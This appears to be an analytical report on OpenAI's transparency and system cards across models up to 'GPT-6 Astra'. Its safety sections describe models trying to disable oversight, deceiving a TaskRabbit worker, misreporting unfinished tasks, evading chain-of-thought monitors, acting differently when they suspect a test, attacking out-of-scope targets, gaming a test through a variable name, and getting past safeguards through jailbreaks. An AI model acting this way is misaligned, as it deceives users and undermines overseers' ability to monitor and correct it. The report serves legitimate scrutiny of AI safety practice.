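A better safety argument than Sutskever's is that if AI becomes more dangerous as it becomes more capable, helping other laboratories catch up leaves less time to make it safe and brings in laboratories that may be less careful. Competition and safety are then hardly separate reasons for secrecy. Some people who worried about AI risk welcomed OpenAI's silence on these grounds and hoped that other developers would copy it. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI's reasons were good, but she thought that individual companies should not be making such decisions and wanted independent third parties to scrutinise the risks.

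This argument applies best to the training method. A full recipe, including what OpenAI had tried and abandoned, could save another developer months of work, and a careless developer could follow it as easily as a careful one. The argument also applies to layer design, though disclosing it would matter less because all the leading laboratories were building variants of the Transformer.

The argument for secrecy is weaker for parameter count, tokens and compute. A rival could use these numbers to plan a budget, but would first need someone to fund the training run. Investors do that when they see evidence that it will work, which OpenAI had already provided by publishing its exam results and loss graphs. Secrecy about compute is also bad for safety, because governments have since used training compute to decide which models need extra scrutiny.

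A detailed account of how OpenAI filtered dangerous material out of its training data might help someone put it back in. But withholding the names of the public web archives a model learned from makes nobody safer, and people looking for bias needed that information. It is difficult to think of any safety reason for withholding details about hardware.

Competition, by contrast, easily explains why OpenAI withheld all seven items. Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, thought OpenAI was "just protecting their place in the market", according to Vice. That seems about right for the hardware but too sweeping for the training recipe. OpenAI never stated which reason applied to which item, so safety appeared to justify withholding all of them.

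### The training passage in later system cards

The system card for each main model after GPT-4 includes a short passage on how OpenAI made the model, under the heading "Model Data and Training" or something similar. OpenAI did not write a report like GPT-4's for these models.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) gives the fullest account of data sources. The card for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers), gives a somewhat shorter one. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) reduced the account to one sentence. OpenAI wrote a new sentence for o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, then reused it with small changes in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) omits most of that sentence.

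| Model | Date of card | What OpenAI states about the sources of the data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Standard machine-learning datasets, web crawls, and paywalled content and archives from partners, one of which it names (Shutterstock); also code, mathematics, images, audio and video; nothing later than October 2023 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Public data, partners' data and in-house datasets, with a few words on each |
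| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | The same three kinds, without the explanation |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | The public internet, partners, and users or human trainers and researchers |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | The same as for o3 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | The same as for GPT-5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | "Diverse datasets" |

The edits between versions are small. For GPT-5, OpenAI changed "other o-series models" to "other models" and swapped the order of two paragraphs. For GPT-5.5, it dropped a mention of its Moderation API, a tool that detects harmful content, and changed the claim that its filters "help prevent" the use of such content to say that they help "prevent or reduce" it. For GPT-6 Astra, it cut the paragraph on data from about a hundred words to 23.

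The one addition is that from o3 onwards OpenAI acknowledges training on information that its users provide, whereas the GPT-4.5 card mentions only "custom datasets developed in-house". Otherwise OpenAI disclosed less over time, dropping the explanation of each kind of data, the named partner, the date the data ends and eventually the list of kinds. None of these losses moves a score on the seven-item checklist by more than half a point, so the scores stay level even though a closer reading shows a slow decline in disclosure.

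OpenAI's paragraph on reasoning hardly changed in the 17 months from o3 to GPT-6 Astra. In it, OpenAI explains that its models learn through reinforcement learning to "refine their thinking process, try different strategies, and recognize their mistakes". This describes what the models do after training, but OpenAI doesn't say how it rewards them, how many problems it trains them on, or how much compute it uses. For InstructGPT, it had published the formula for the reward and the exact strength of the penalty in it.

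OpenAI wrote that the GPT-4.5 card "outlines how we built and trained GPT-4.5", and called the model its largest, with more than ten times GPT-4's "computational efficiency". The newsletter article *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed, and guesses from another of OpenAI's remarks that the model took perhaps ten times as much compute as its predecessor. Neither the efficiency claim nor that remark is enough for a mark for compute, because efficiency is not an amount of compute and OpenAI has not disclosed the amount for GPT-4. "Largest" might count as a lower bound on parameters, since it implies more than GPT-3's 175 billion, but OpenAI gives no figure.

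GPT-5 is a system of several models, and its system card describes how they fit together. A fast model, gpt-5-main, answers most questions, and gpt-5-thinking takes the harder ones. Each has a smaller "mini" version, and developers can also use an even smaller "nano" version of the thinking model. A router chooses a model for each question, and it keeps learning from signals such as when users switch models by hand, which answers people prefer and whether answers are correct. The card also lists the older model that each new model replaces. These details help users understand what ChatGPT is doing, but OpenAI gives no parameter count or layer design for any component, so GPT-5 scores nothing on the checklist.

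### Facts about GPT-6 Astra from outside its card

Judged on its system card alone, GPT-6 Astra would score 0.5 out of 7, for the mention of reinforcement learning. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, has dozens of benchmark scores but no figures for parameters, tokens or compute. OpenAI released more information in two other places.

The first is a form required by the European Union's AI Act, under which developers must publish a summary of what their models trained on. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI ticked the largest size range for every kind of data: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It named Common Crawl, as it had for GPT-3, and its own web crawler, GPTBot. It listed GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as earlier models that generated artificial training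 data, and confirmed that it may train on people's conversations with ChatGPT unless they opt out. The newest data dated from 6 August 2026, four weeks before the release.

The answers are still coarse. The top box for text covers both 11 trillion tokens and 100 trillion. When asked for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI listed only kinds of website, such as "legal and government resources". Even so, the form raises GPT-6 Astra's score by one point, with 0.5 for data sources and 0.5 for tokens. The same form exists for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI put on the European market in December 2025, and for GPT-5.5, which followed in April 2026.

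The second source of these details is the press. OpenAI announced that it had trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, identified the chips as Grace Blackwell in a post quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. GPT-5.5 was trained on Nvidia's GB200 systems in Abilene, Texas, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Adds 3GW Compute Capacity in Last 90 Days Alone*. The checklist counts only OpenAI's own publications, so GPT-6 Astra gets 0 for hardware, which is harsh. In 2023 OpenAI had listed hardware among the details too sensitive to publish. By 2026 it was advertising the model by its number of chips, so safety was probably never the reason for withholding hardware details.

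### gpt-oss, the exception

On 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5, OpenAI released the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, for anyone to download. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, calls this a notable shift in OpenAI's stance. OpenAI's accompanying *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) has the kind of detail that the company had last published for GPT-3.

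The larger model has 116.8 billion parameters in 36 layers, each 2,880 units wide. It is a "mixture of experts": each layer contains 128 small networks, and the model uses only the four it scores highest for each token. It therefore uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, which reduces the computation needed to run it. OpenAI also gives the number of attention heads, how far back in the text each layer can look, and the number format that lets the model fit on a single 80-gigabyte chip. The smaller model has 20.9 billion parameters in 24 layers. Parameter count and layer design each score 1.

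Hardware also scores 1. OpenAI trained both models on Nvidia H100 chips, and the larger one took 2.1 million chip-hours. Compute scores 0.5, because OpenAI does not state the total but the chip-hours give an upper limit. An H100 does at most about a thousand trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision common in training, so 2.1 million hours would come to about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 24 times GPT-3's total. The true figure is probably well below that, because chips rarely run at full speed.

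The card is vague about data. OpenAI describes "trillions of tokens" of text focused on science, coding and general knowledge, with a cutoff of June 2024 and hazardous biological information filtered out. It names no sources. For later training, it used "similar CoT RL techniques as OpenAI o3" (reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning), but it gives no settings. Data sources, tokens and training method each score 0.5. The total is 5, compared with 4 for GPT-2 and 6 for GPT-3.

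Some of this openness was unavoidable, because people who download a model can count its parameters and need its layer design to run it. But OpenAI chose to publish the chip-hours, which nobody could have worked out from the weights. It withheld the data and the details of reinforcement learning, the knowledge most likely to carry over to the models it sells.

OpenAI therefore had no fixed policy against publishing how it built its models. In one week, under the same board and legal form, it scored 5 for one release and 1 for another. It decided what to disclose product by product, and within gpt-oss item by item. The choices look more like commercial judgement than caution. OpenAI had stronger models to sell, and rivals could learn little from the design of gpt-oss because developers such as DeepSeek had already published comparable details of their own models.

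The release also bears on the safety reason OpenAI gave for withholding details of GPT-4. Sutskever had predicted that "in a few years" everyone would see that open-sourcing AI was unwise. Less than two and a half years later, OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored 90.0% on MMLU, above GPT-4's 86.4%, and came close to o4-mini on reasoning tests. Before the release, OpenAI trained versions of the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that they stayed below its High threshold. Publishing the weights is consistent with Sutskever's principle, which concerned far more powerful systems. But if those weights were safe to publish, the parameter count of GPT-4, an older and weaker model, can hardly have been dangerous to disclose, and OpenAI had still not disclosed it in August 2025.

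### Scores from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra

GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5 all get the same marks on every item, so they share a column.

| Item | GPT-4 (March 2023) | GPT-4o, o1, GPT-4.5, o3, GPT-5, each (2024–2025) | gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter count | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer design | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Data sources | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
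| Number of training tokens | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Training compute | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Hardware | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Training method | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **1.5** | **1** | **5** | **1.5** |

The half marks are again debatable. A strict scorer could lower gpt-oss-120b to 4 by giving no credit for "trillions of tokens" or for a compute figure that readers have to estimate. The same scorer could lower GPT-6 Astra to 0.5 by ignoring the European form. A generous scorer could raise GPT-4.5 to 1.5 for the word "largest" and GPT-6 Astra to 2 for what OpenAI told the press about its chips. With any of these changes, gpt-oss-120b still scores at least twice as high as every other model in the table.

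Whether gpt-oss belongs in the sequence matters more. If it does, the score rises by four points after o3 and falls by four points two days later, which fits neither a step pattern nor a steady decline. OpenAI did not present gpt-oss as its best model, so it could reasonably be treated as a separate product line. Without it, every model from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5 in August 2025 scores between 1 and 1.5.

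## What the safety documents contain

OpenAI's early safety evidence appeared in research papers. Since GPT-4, most has appeared in system cards, which cover risks that OpenAI did not test for in 2019, such as help with biological weapons.

| Document | Length | Main risks covered | Named outside organisations | One unfavourable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 release report (2019) | 25 pages, plus appendices | Disinformation, extremism, detection of machine-written text, bias | Four universities and institutes | Text from larger models is harder to detect |
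| GPT-3 paper, section on broader impacts (2020) | About 5 pages | Misuse, bias, energy use | None | GPT-3 associates most occupations with men |
| GPT-4 system card (2023) | 60 pages | Twelve areas, from false statements to weapons | Alignment Research Center | The released model still reinforces social biases |
| o1 system card (2024) | About 50 pages | Prohibited content, deception, four severe risks | Apollo Research, METR, Gray Swan | o1 sometimes tried to switch off its oversight in a test |
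| GPT-5 system card (2025) | About 20,000 words | Prohibited content, deception, three severe risks | Nine, including METR and two government institutes | The fast model did worse than GPT-4o on some prohibited content |
| GPT-6 Astra system card (2026) | About 30,000 words, plus later appendices | The same, plus unauthorised actions and how well people can monitor the model | Five, including the UK's AI Security Institute | The model's reasoning is harder to monitor |

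The last two lengths are in words because OpenAI now publishes its cards as web pages. With charts, the 20,000 words of GPT-5's card would fill about as many pages as GPT-4's card. GPT-6 Astra's card is about 50% longer.

### Nine months of study for GPT-2, five pages for GPT-3

OpenAI held back the full GPT-2 for most of 2019, which left time to study it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) reports what OpenAI and its four partners found. The partners worked under a legal agreement or through a secure interface, and an appendix includes a generic version of the agreement.

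Researchers at Cornell University had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times article and asked people whether the result was credible. They said yes about 66% of the time for the 355-million-parameter model and about 75% for the two larger models, which was statistically similar to the rate for real articles. The researchers had picked the most readable three or four of every 20 stories, which made GPT-2 look better, so they ran a second study without hand-picking. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, trained copies of GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that the copies quickly learned each ideology.

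OpenAI did its own research on detecting GPT-2's text. A simple program could tell the smallest model's text from human writing with 88% accuracy and the largest model's with 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. A better detector reached about 95%. OpenAI published the detector's code, a large sample of GPT-2's output and finally the full model's weights, so anyone could repeat the test. Solaiman and colleagues also corrected an earlier version of their report, which had said that the 774-million-parameter model sometimes wrote better than the largest. OpenAI added a short model card, which warned against using GPT-2 where the text has to be true.

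The GPT-3 paper has about five pages on the model's wider effects and mentions no outside testers. Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 the start of a sentence about each of 388 occupations. For 83% of them, it was more likely to continue with a word for a man than a word for a woman. It also used words such as "terrorism" more often with Islam than with other religions. The paper prints the sentence openings, so anyone with access to GPT-3 could try them. But the pages on misuse mostly discuss who might misuse a language model, and include few measurements of what GPT-3 could do for such people.

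### GPT-4's outside testers and before-and-after examples

The system card takes up 60 of the 98 pages of the GPT-4 report (OpenAI, 2023). More than 50 outside experts had tried to make the model misbehave, a practice called red teaming. OpenAI thanks them by name but does not say who found what. The report separately describes the work of only one organisation, the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose testing team later became METR. The center tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather money and computing power, and found that the model was bad at this. In one exercise, GPT-4 got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) by claiming to have poor eyesight.

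The most readable evidence in the GPT-4 system card is a set of paired answers to dangerous questions, one from "GPT-4-early", which had little safety training, and one from "GPT-4-launch", the version OpenAI released. The early version usually helps, while the launch version usually refuses. The pairs show what the safety training was meant to change, but OpenAI chose the questions, and a few examples can't show how often the training fails. OpenAI also reports that GPT-4 answered 82% fewer prohibited requests than GPT-3.5, but it did not publish the requests.

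The GPT-4 System Card includes jailbreaks that still worked on the launch version. OpenAI also acknowledges there that both the early and launch versions "continue to reinforce social biases and worldviews". OpenAI did its own red teaming of the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before the release. Its earlier testing was on similar versions.

The o1 card of December 2024 gave rates for some of the behavior in these anecdotes. When Apollo Research gave o1 a goal to pursue at all costs and let it discover that it was being monitored, o1 tried to disable the oversight in 5% of runs. OpenAI also graded o1 on four severe risks, rating it medium on weapons of mass destruction and persuasion, and low on cyberattacks and the ability to act on its own.

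### Where GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o

OpenAI compares each half of GPT-5 with an older model, the fast gpt-5-main with GPT-4o and gpt-5-thinking with o3. It had long tested for prohibited content with one standard set of prompts, but recent models passed nearly all of them, so the results no longer distinguished better models from worse ones. OpenAI added a harder set, the Production Benchmarks, and announced that it would soon stop publishing the old one. The new prompts resemble real conversations with ChatGPT, in several languages and with many turns. The score is the share of replies that another language model judges safe.

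On the harder set, gpt-5-thinking generally matched or beat o3, but gpt-5-main scored below GPT-4o in five categories. OpenAI attributed three of the drops to chance, but the other two, for hateful threats and sexual exploitation, were statistically significant. On hateful threats, OpenAI noted that o4-mini scored about the same (0.724). On sexual exploitation, its researchers read the replies and judged the violations low in severity. gpt-5-main also got worse at putting a developer's instructions before a user's. OpenAI promised improvements in all these areas.

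OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these results, since it could have left out the harder test. Its explanations are less persuasive. Most people moving to gpt-5-main were coming from GPT-4o, so o4-mini's score does little to reassure them. Nobody outside OpenAI can read the replies that OpenAI judged mild.

### Deception in GPT-5 and o3

OpenAI calls a reply deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, for example by reporting a job as finished when it isn't. o3 sometimes did this. OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting so. It then measured how often each model's replies were deceptive:

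| Test | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with an obstacle that the model can't remove | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| Web research with broken tools | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Questions about an image that is missing | 0.09 | 0.87 |

These are large improvements, but the three tests closely match the three settings in which OpenAI had trained the model to be honest. A fourth test, AbstentionBench, came from outside researchers and uses questions that have no proper answer. On this test, gpt-5-thinking correctly declined to answer 53% of the time, compared with 44% for o3. The smaller gain suggests that some of the improvement in honesty is specific to situations like those in training.

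OpenAI also used another language model as a monitor to read both models' reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's. On a separate internal dataset, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. Those figures may not hold in everyday use, where deception may be much rarer. The card does not give the rate at which the monitor wrongly flagged honest responses, but a rate of even 1% would make nearly half of gpt-5-thinking's flags false alarms.

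### Rating GPT-5 High for biology as a precaution

OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking as High in biology and chemistry, a level that requires extra safeguards, but said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. The model beat the median expert's score of 22.1% on virology problems but fell short of the median expert's 42% on questions about mistakes in published laboratory procedures. It scored one percentage point more than o3 on unpublished procedures and less than o3 on questions about hands-on knowledge. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found the two models about equally capable.

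OpenAI had not rated o3 High, so the scores alone don't explain the new rating. OpenAI said it chose the rating mainly to prepare the organisation for more capable versions. Erring in this direction is sensible, because a mistake would lead to some unnecessary safeguards. But the rating was a judgement, and readers can't check it against the scores because some support it and others don't. OpenAI could use the same discretion to leave a later model below the threshold.

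The card provides firmer evidence on the safeguards. Nineteen biologists spent about 380 hours looking for jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safety training. They reported 46. OpenAI judged that three of these contained information of practical use for a weapon, and found that its monitor would have blocked all three. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, found one jailbreak that got past every layer of safeguards, which OpenAI was still fixing when it published the card on launch day.

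### The finding about GPT-6 Astra's reasoning

OpenAI uses monitors to read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes seven points about GPT-6 Astra. Most describe improvements, but the fifth is that the model's "monitorability has decreased". Astra's written reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra has more control over what it writes there. OpenAI found this mainly in tests that told the model to avoid detection. It found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside unrelated text.

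UK AISI separately found that Astra had abilities that could help it avoid monitoring, but the institute did not test whether the model did so. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, commented publicly on the result. It also quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. A day before OpenAI announced the rollout, he had written that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

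This is the strongest evidence that OpenAI's cards are more than advertising. A company has little reason to invent such a weakness, so readers can believe it without repeating the tests. The favourable results need more checking. For example, OpenAI justified the release partly by simulating 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. But OpenAI judged misbehaviour by reading the models' reasoning. If Astra's reasoning reveals less, part of the difference may be misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

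Other tests avoid the problem by measuring what the models did. OpenAI set both models extremely hard hacking exercises and placed an easier target outside the permitted area. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. In UK AISI's own simulated exercises, Astra took malicious actions against outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. That fell to 2 of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly. Both models may also behave differently when a task seems to be a test. Apollo Research found suspicions of being tested in 41% to 51% of Astra's samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. The card includes Apollo's conclusion that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

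### Tests that readers can't see

The card describes most of these tests in a paragraph or two and gives the scores. It doesn't include the Production Benchmark prompts, the full instructions to the model that grades the replies, or the replies themselves.

OpenAI has two main reasons for withholding details of its tests and safeguards. The first is that published tests soon end up in training data. Astra's results support this. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public hacking test, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded only by recalling a different known one. OpenAI warned that the scores might be inflated and built a private version from flaws discovered after Astra's training data ended, on which Astra scored 31.5%. The second reason is security: OpenAI publishes only a summary of its internal report on safeguards because the full version could help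 attackers. Both reasons are good for the most dangerous subjects but weaker for ordinary prohibited content, where OpenAI could publish a sample of prompts and keep the rest private.

Secrecy matters because small choices of method can change a result:

- On a test of hands-on biological knowledge, Astra scored 63%, or 90% if its refusals count as correct answers. The threshold for concern was 80%. OpenAI used the higher figure, which was the cautious choice.
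- In a test of protein design, OpenAI found that some earlier versions of Astra had worked out how many answers were correct from the name of a variable, which included the phrase "single_true". It retired the test.
- On HealthBench, a public medical test, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores 19 days after release because it had set the test up wrongly.

OpenAI disclosed the issue in each case, which is reassuring about its honesty. The cases also show that such errors happen, and when a test is private, only OpenAI can find them.

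OpenAI also changes its tests often, which makes trends hard to follow. In August 2025, gpt-5-thinking's replies were deceptive 11% of the time when its browsing tools were broken. A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention a missing search tool 77.8% of the time. The newer model may be much less honest, or the newer test may be much harder, and readers can't tell which without scores for both models on the same test. OpenAI has a sound reason to replace tests that have become too easy for its models, and it warns in the Astra card against comparing its scores with those in older cards.

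### The o1 checkpoint dispute

OpenAI keeps adjusting a model while outside groups test it, so test results may come from an earlier checkpoint, or saved version, than the one released. In December 2024 Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, complained in a post titled *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that this was true of many of the card's results. Those results could therefore reflect a weaker model than the released o1.

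On 20 December, 15 days after the release, OpenAI added a passage to the o1 system card that named two checkpoints. It had run the tests for prohibited content on the released version, but the tests for severe risks and the outside red teaming on a "near-final" one. OpenAI said that both versions had the same base model and that the later training had only made small improvements in following instructions and formats. It had concluded that the earlier results still applied. It also noted that the card did not cover a further update to o1 on 17 December.

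The reply is reasonable for a biology quiz, since a little extra training in formats adds no knowledge of viruses. It is less convincing for tests in which a model must use tools over many steps. A model can fail those simply by giving a command in the wrong format, so better formatting might raise the score considerably. A comparison of the two checkpoints on even one test of severe risk would have largely settled the argument, but OpenAI did not publish one.

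OpenAI was more direct about this in 2023. The GPT-4 system card states that the Alignment Research Center did not test the final model, and that the final model had improved in ways relevant to what had limited earlier versions. By OpenAI's own account, then, a small late change to a model can matter.

Testing has to start before a model is finished if the results are to affect the release, so some mismatch between the tested and released versions is unavoidable. The later cards identify the tested versions more clearly. The GPT-5 card gives the dates of the versions SecureBio tested, 13 July and 26 July. OpenAI says Apollo tested a "near-final, representative version" of Astra, though readers have to trust OpenAI that it was representative.

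### Results borrowed from another model

A related problem arises when OpenAI tests one model and applies the results to another. GPT-5's Pro setting runs several lines of reasoning in parallel. OpenAI did not repeat its general safety tests on Pro, because it considered Pro to be gpt-5-thinking with more computation and the existing results to be "strong proxies". It did test Pro on biology, because the model was close to the High threshold and the extra computation could raise its scores.

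That division seems fair. The number of attempts a model makes probably has little effect on whether it refuses a request, but may greatly affect its ability to solve a hard problem. However, the same argument applies to hacking, and the card gives no separate hacking results for Pro.

The GPT-5 card also contains an example of such assumptions failing. OpenAI had models attack simulated computer networks, with 30 attempts at each. Without hints, gpt-5-thinking broke into none of them. The smaller gpt-5-thinking-mini broke into one network twice and, with hints, became the first model to complete a scenario based on an online shop. OpenAI thinks the larger model tended to stop sooner. If OpenAI had tested only the larger model and assumed that the smaller one was weaker, it would have missed the smaller model's successes.

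OpenAI later made a similar assumption about GPT-6 Luna, the smallest model in the family. It did not test Luna for Critical biological ability because Luna had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for High ability. This is better than assuming that small models are weak, because it rests on measured scores in the same field. But a low score on laboratory troubleshooting may not guarantee a low score on designing proteins.

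OpenAI also reused safeguards for GPT-5. The monitors came from ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, and OpenAI reprinted their old test results instead of running the tests again, reasoning that the monitors were the same. However, the monitors now had to read conversations from a different model. OpenAI did test the whole system again through red teaming.

Readers increasingly have to gather the evidence on a model from several documents. OpenAI's index of cards, *Deployment safety*, lists GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the Astra card, and the safeguards for GPT-6 Luna are in the GPT-5.6 card.

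### How much an outsider can check

The GPT-5 card lists 13 tests for severe risks. Four of the six on AI research and programming use public benchmarks. One of the two on hacking draws on public puzzles, but OpenAI doesn't list them. Four of the five on biology are private, and the fifth is OpenAI's own adaptation of a public set. Outsiders are therefore least able to repeat the tests behind the most serious claims.

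Even on a public benchmark, outsiders may not get the same score as OpenAI. For some tests, OpenAI used "helpful-only" versions of its models, which are trained not to refuse and aren't available to the public. It also let GPT-5 produce longer outputs than customers could get, and noted that its score on a well-known programming test might therefore differ from the one in the launch announcement. The card's tests for factual errors are the easiest to check. OpenAI took questions from two public collections, named o3 as the grader and printed the full grading instructions, so anyone willing to pay for the computing could run nearly the same test.

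For everything else, readers depend on the outside testers. Their testing is the biggest improvement since GPT-3, especially when they publish their own accounts, as METR did for GPT-5. But OpenAI decides who can test a model, how long they have and what they can see. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 and relied partly on OpenAI's assurances about how it had trained the model. Apollo had three days with Astra. METR also pointed out that if it had found a serious danger, the best time to act would already have passed, because a model can be misused inside the company or stolen before its release.

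*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) identified another weakness, which is that testers may worry about losing early access if they publish unflattering results. It proposed that a neutral board choose who gets access. The critical passages from Apollo and UK AISI in the Astra card suggest that this worry has not stopped them from being critical, though outsiders cannot see what a tester chose to leave out.

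The Astra card gives less detail than GPT-5's about outside testing of safeguards. For GPT-5, OpenAI reported that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, spent 80 hours attacking the biological safeguards, and that testers recruited through the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts, of which 277 succeeded against the model itself. For Astra, OpenAI reports that four private organisations found no jailbreak that met its criteria for severity. It doesn't name them, give their hours, or say how many less severe jailbreaks they found.

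The longer documents have therefore given outsiders somewhat more to check, mostly public benchmarks and the findings of named testers. But most of the new material describes private tests, often on versions of a model that the public never gets to use. In November 2019, anyone who doubted OpenAI's figures on detecting GPT-2's text could download the model and the detector and measure the accuracy themselves. The claim that GPT-6 Astra falls short of the Critical level in biology matters far more, but nobody can check it that way.

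## Launch dates and system card dates

Most of the tests in OpenAI's system cards are private, so for most people the card is the only evidence about a new model's risks. If OpenAI publishes the card after launch, people start using the model without that evidence. The table below gives the launch date and card date of thirteen releases, including the main models from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra and the best-known releases with a late or missing card.

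The table also lists who first had access to each release, because OpenAI has treated some launches as too limited to need a system card. ChatGPT has a free version and several paid plans, including Plus at $20 a month and Pro at $200. Developers pay separately to use the models through the API.

| Release | First users | Launch | System card | Publication gap (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Plus plan; API by waiting list | 14 March 2023 | 14 March 2023 | 0 |
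| GPT-4 Turbo | API | 6 November 2023 | None | – |
| GPT-4o | ChatGPT, including free users; API | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 |
| o1-preview | Plus plan; some API users | 12 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 0 |
| Deep research | Pro plan only | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 |
| GPT-4.5 | Pro plan; API | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | API | 14 April 2025 | None | – |
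| o3 | Plus and higher plans; API | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| o3-pro | Higher-priced plans; API | 10 June 2025 | None | – |
| GPT-5 | All ChatGPT users; API | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Higher-priced plans; API | 5 March 2026 | None | – |
| GPT-5.5 | Paid ChatGPT plans; Codex | April 2026 | April 2026 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Selected business customers | 3 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | 0 |

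GPT-5.5 counts as having no gap between its launch and its system card because OpenAI wrote the card as a launch document ("We are releasing GPT‑5.5") and then updated it for the API on 24 April.

Seven of the thirteen releases had a system card on launch day, two got one later, and four never got one. For the nine with a card, the median delay from launch to card was 0 days and the mean was 12 days.

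Changing one launch date can change the median. If a missing card counts as later than any published one, the median gap for all thirteen is still 0, but only because exactly seven had a card on time. Microsoft confirmed on the day OpenAI launched GPT-4 that its Bing chatbot had been running an early version of the model since 7 February 2023. Counting from that date, GPT-4's gap is 35 days and the median for all thirteen rises to 23.

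The 31% figure depends on which releases are counted. Adding o1, o3-mini, gpt-oss and GPT-5.4 Thinking, which all had a system card on launch day, would lower it to 24%. Either way, the releases without a launch-day card are spread over 2023, 2025 and 2026, with no clear trend.

The earliest of them attracted little attention. Before the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, OpenAI had called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability, according to Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism. OpenAI launched GPT-4 Turbo four days after the summit ended.

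### GPT-4o and its 87 days

GPT-4o had the longest gap in the table, and that gap affected far more people than the one for deep research because OpenAI gave GPT-4o to free users as well as paying ones. At launch, OpenAI said a system card would follow and briefly reported that GPT-4o scored no higher than Medium on any of the severe risks it had tested for.

The card was delayed because of GPT-4o's new voice mode, which could hold a spoken conversation and raised new risks such as imitating a person's voice. In May, OpenAI released only text and images and held voice back for more work. A small group of subscribers got the new voice mode at the end of July, and most paying users got it in September. The card, which deals largely with voice, came out between those dates, roughly on time for voice but almost three months late for text. OpenAI could have published a card on text in May and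 added the part on voice later.

OpenAI stated in its submission to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that red teamers had access to versions of the model "for several months before deployment". According to the GPT-4o card, that testing ran from early March to late June 2024, so it began about ten weeks before the May launch and continued for about six weeks after it. OpenAI's statement is accurate for the voice mode but somewhat overstates the pre-launch testing of the version that most people used that spring.

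### Deep research: a card for Plus, but not for Pro

Deep research is a ChatGPT feature that searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report. OpenAI launched it on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to the $200 Pro plan, who could make 100 requests a month. It ran on an early version of o3, which OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI had published a system card for the much smaller o3-mini two days before the launch.

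Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *We're in Deep Research* (2025) that OpenAI launched Deep Research with no system card, no discussion of red teaming and no public explanation of why these were missing. When he asked, OpenAI replied that it had tested the early version of o3 before the launch and rated it Medium, and promised a system card "when we widen access to Plus users". Mowshowitz understood OpenAI's position to be that it tests a model before even a limited release, but has to publish its findings only when the model reaches Plus users, free users or the API.

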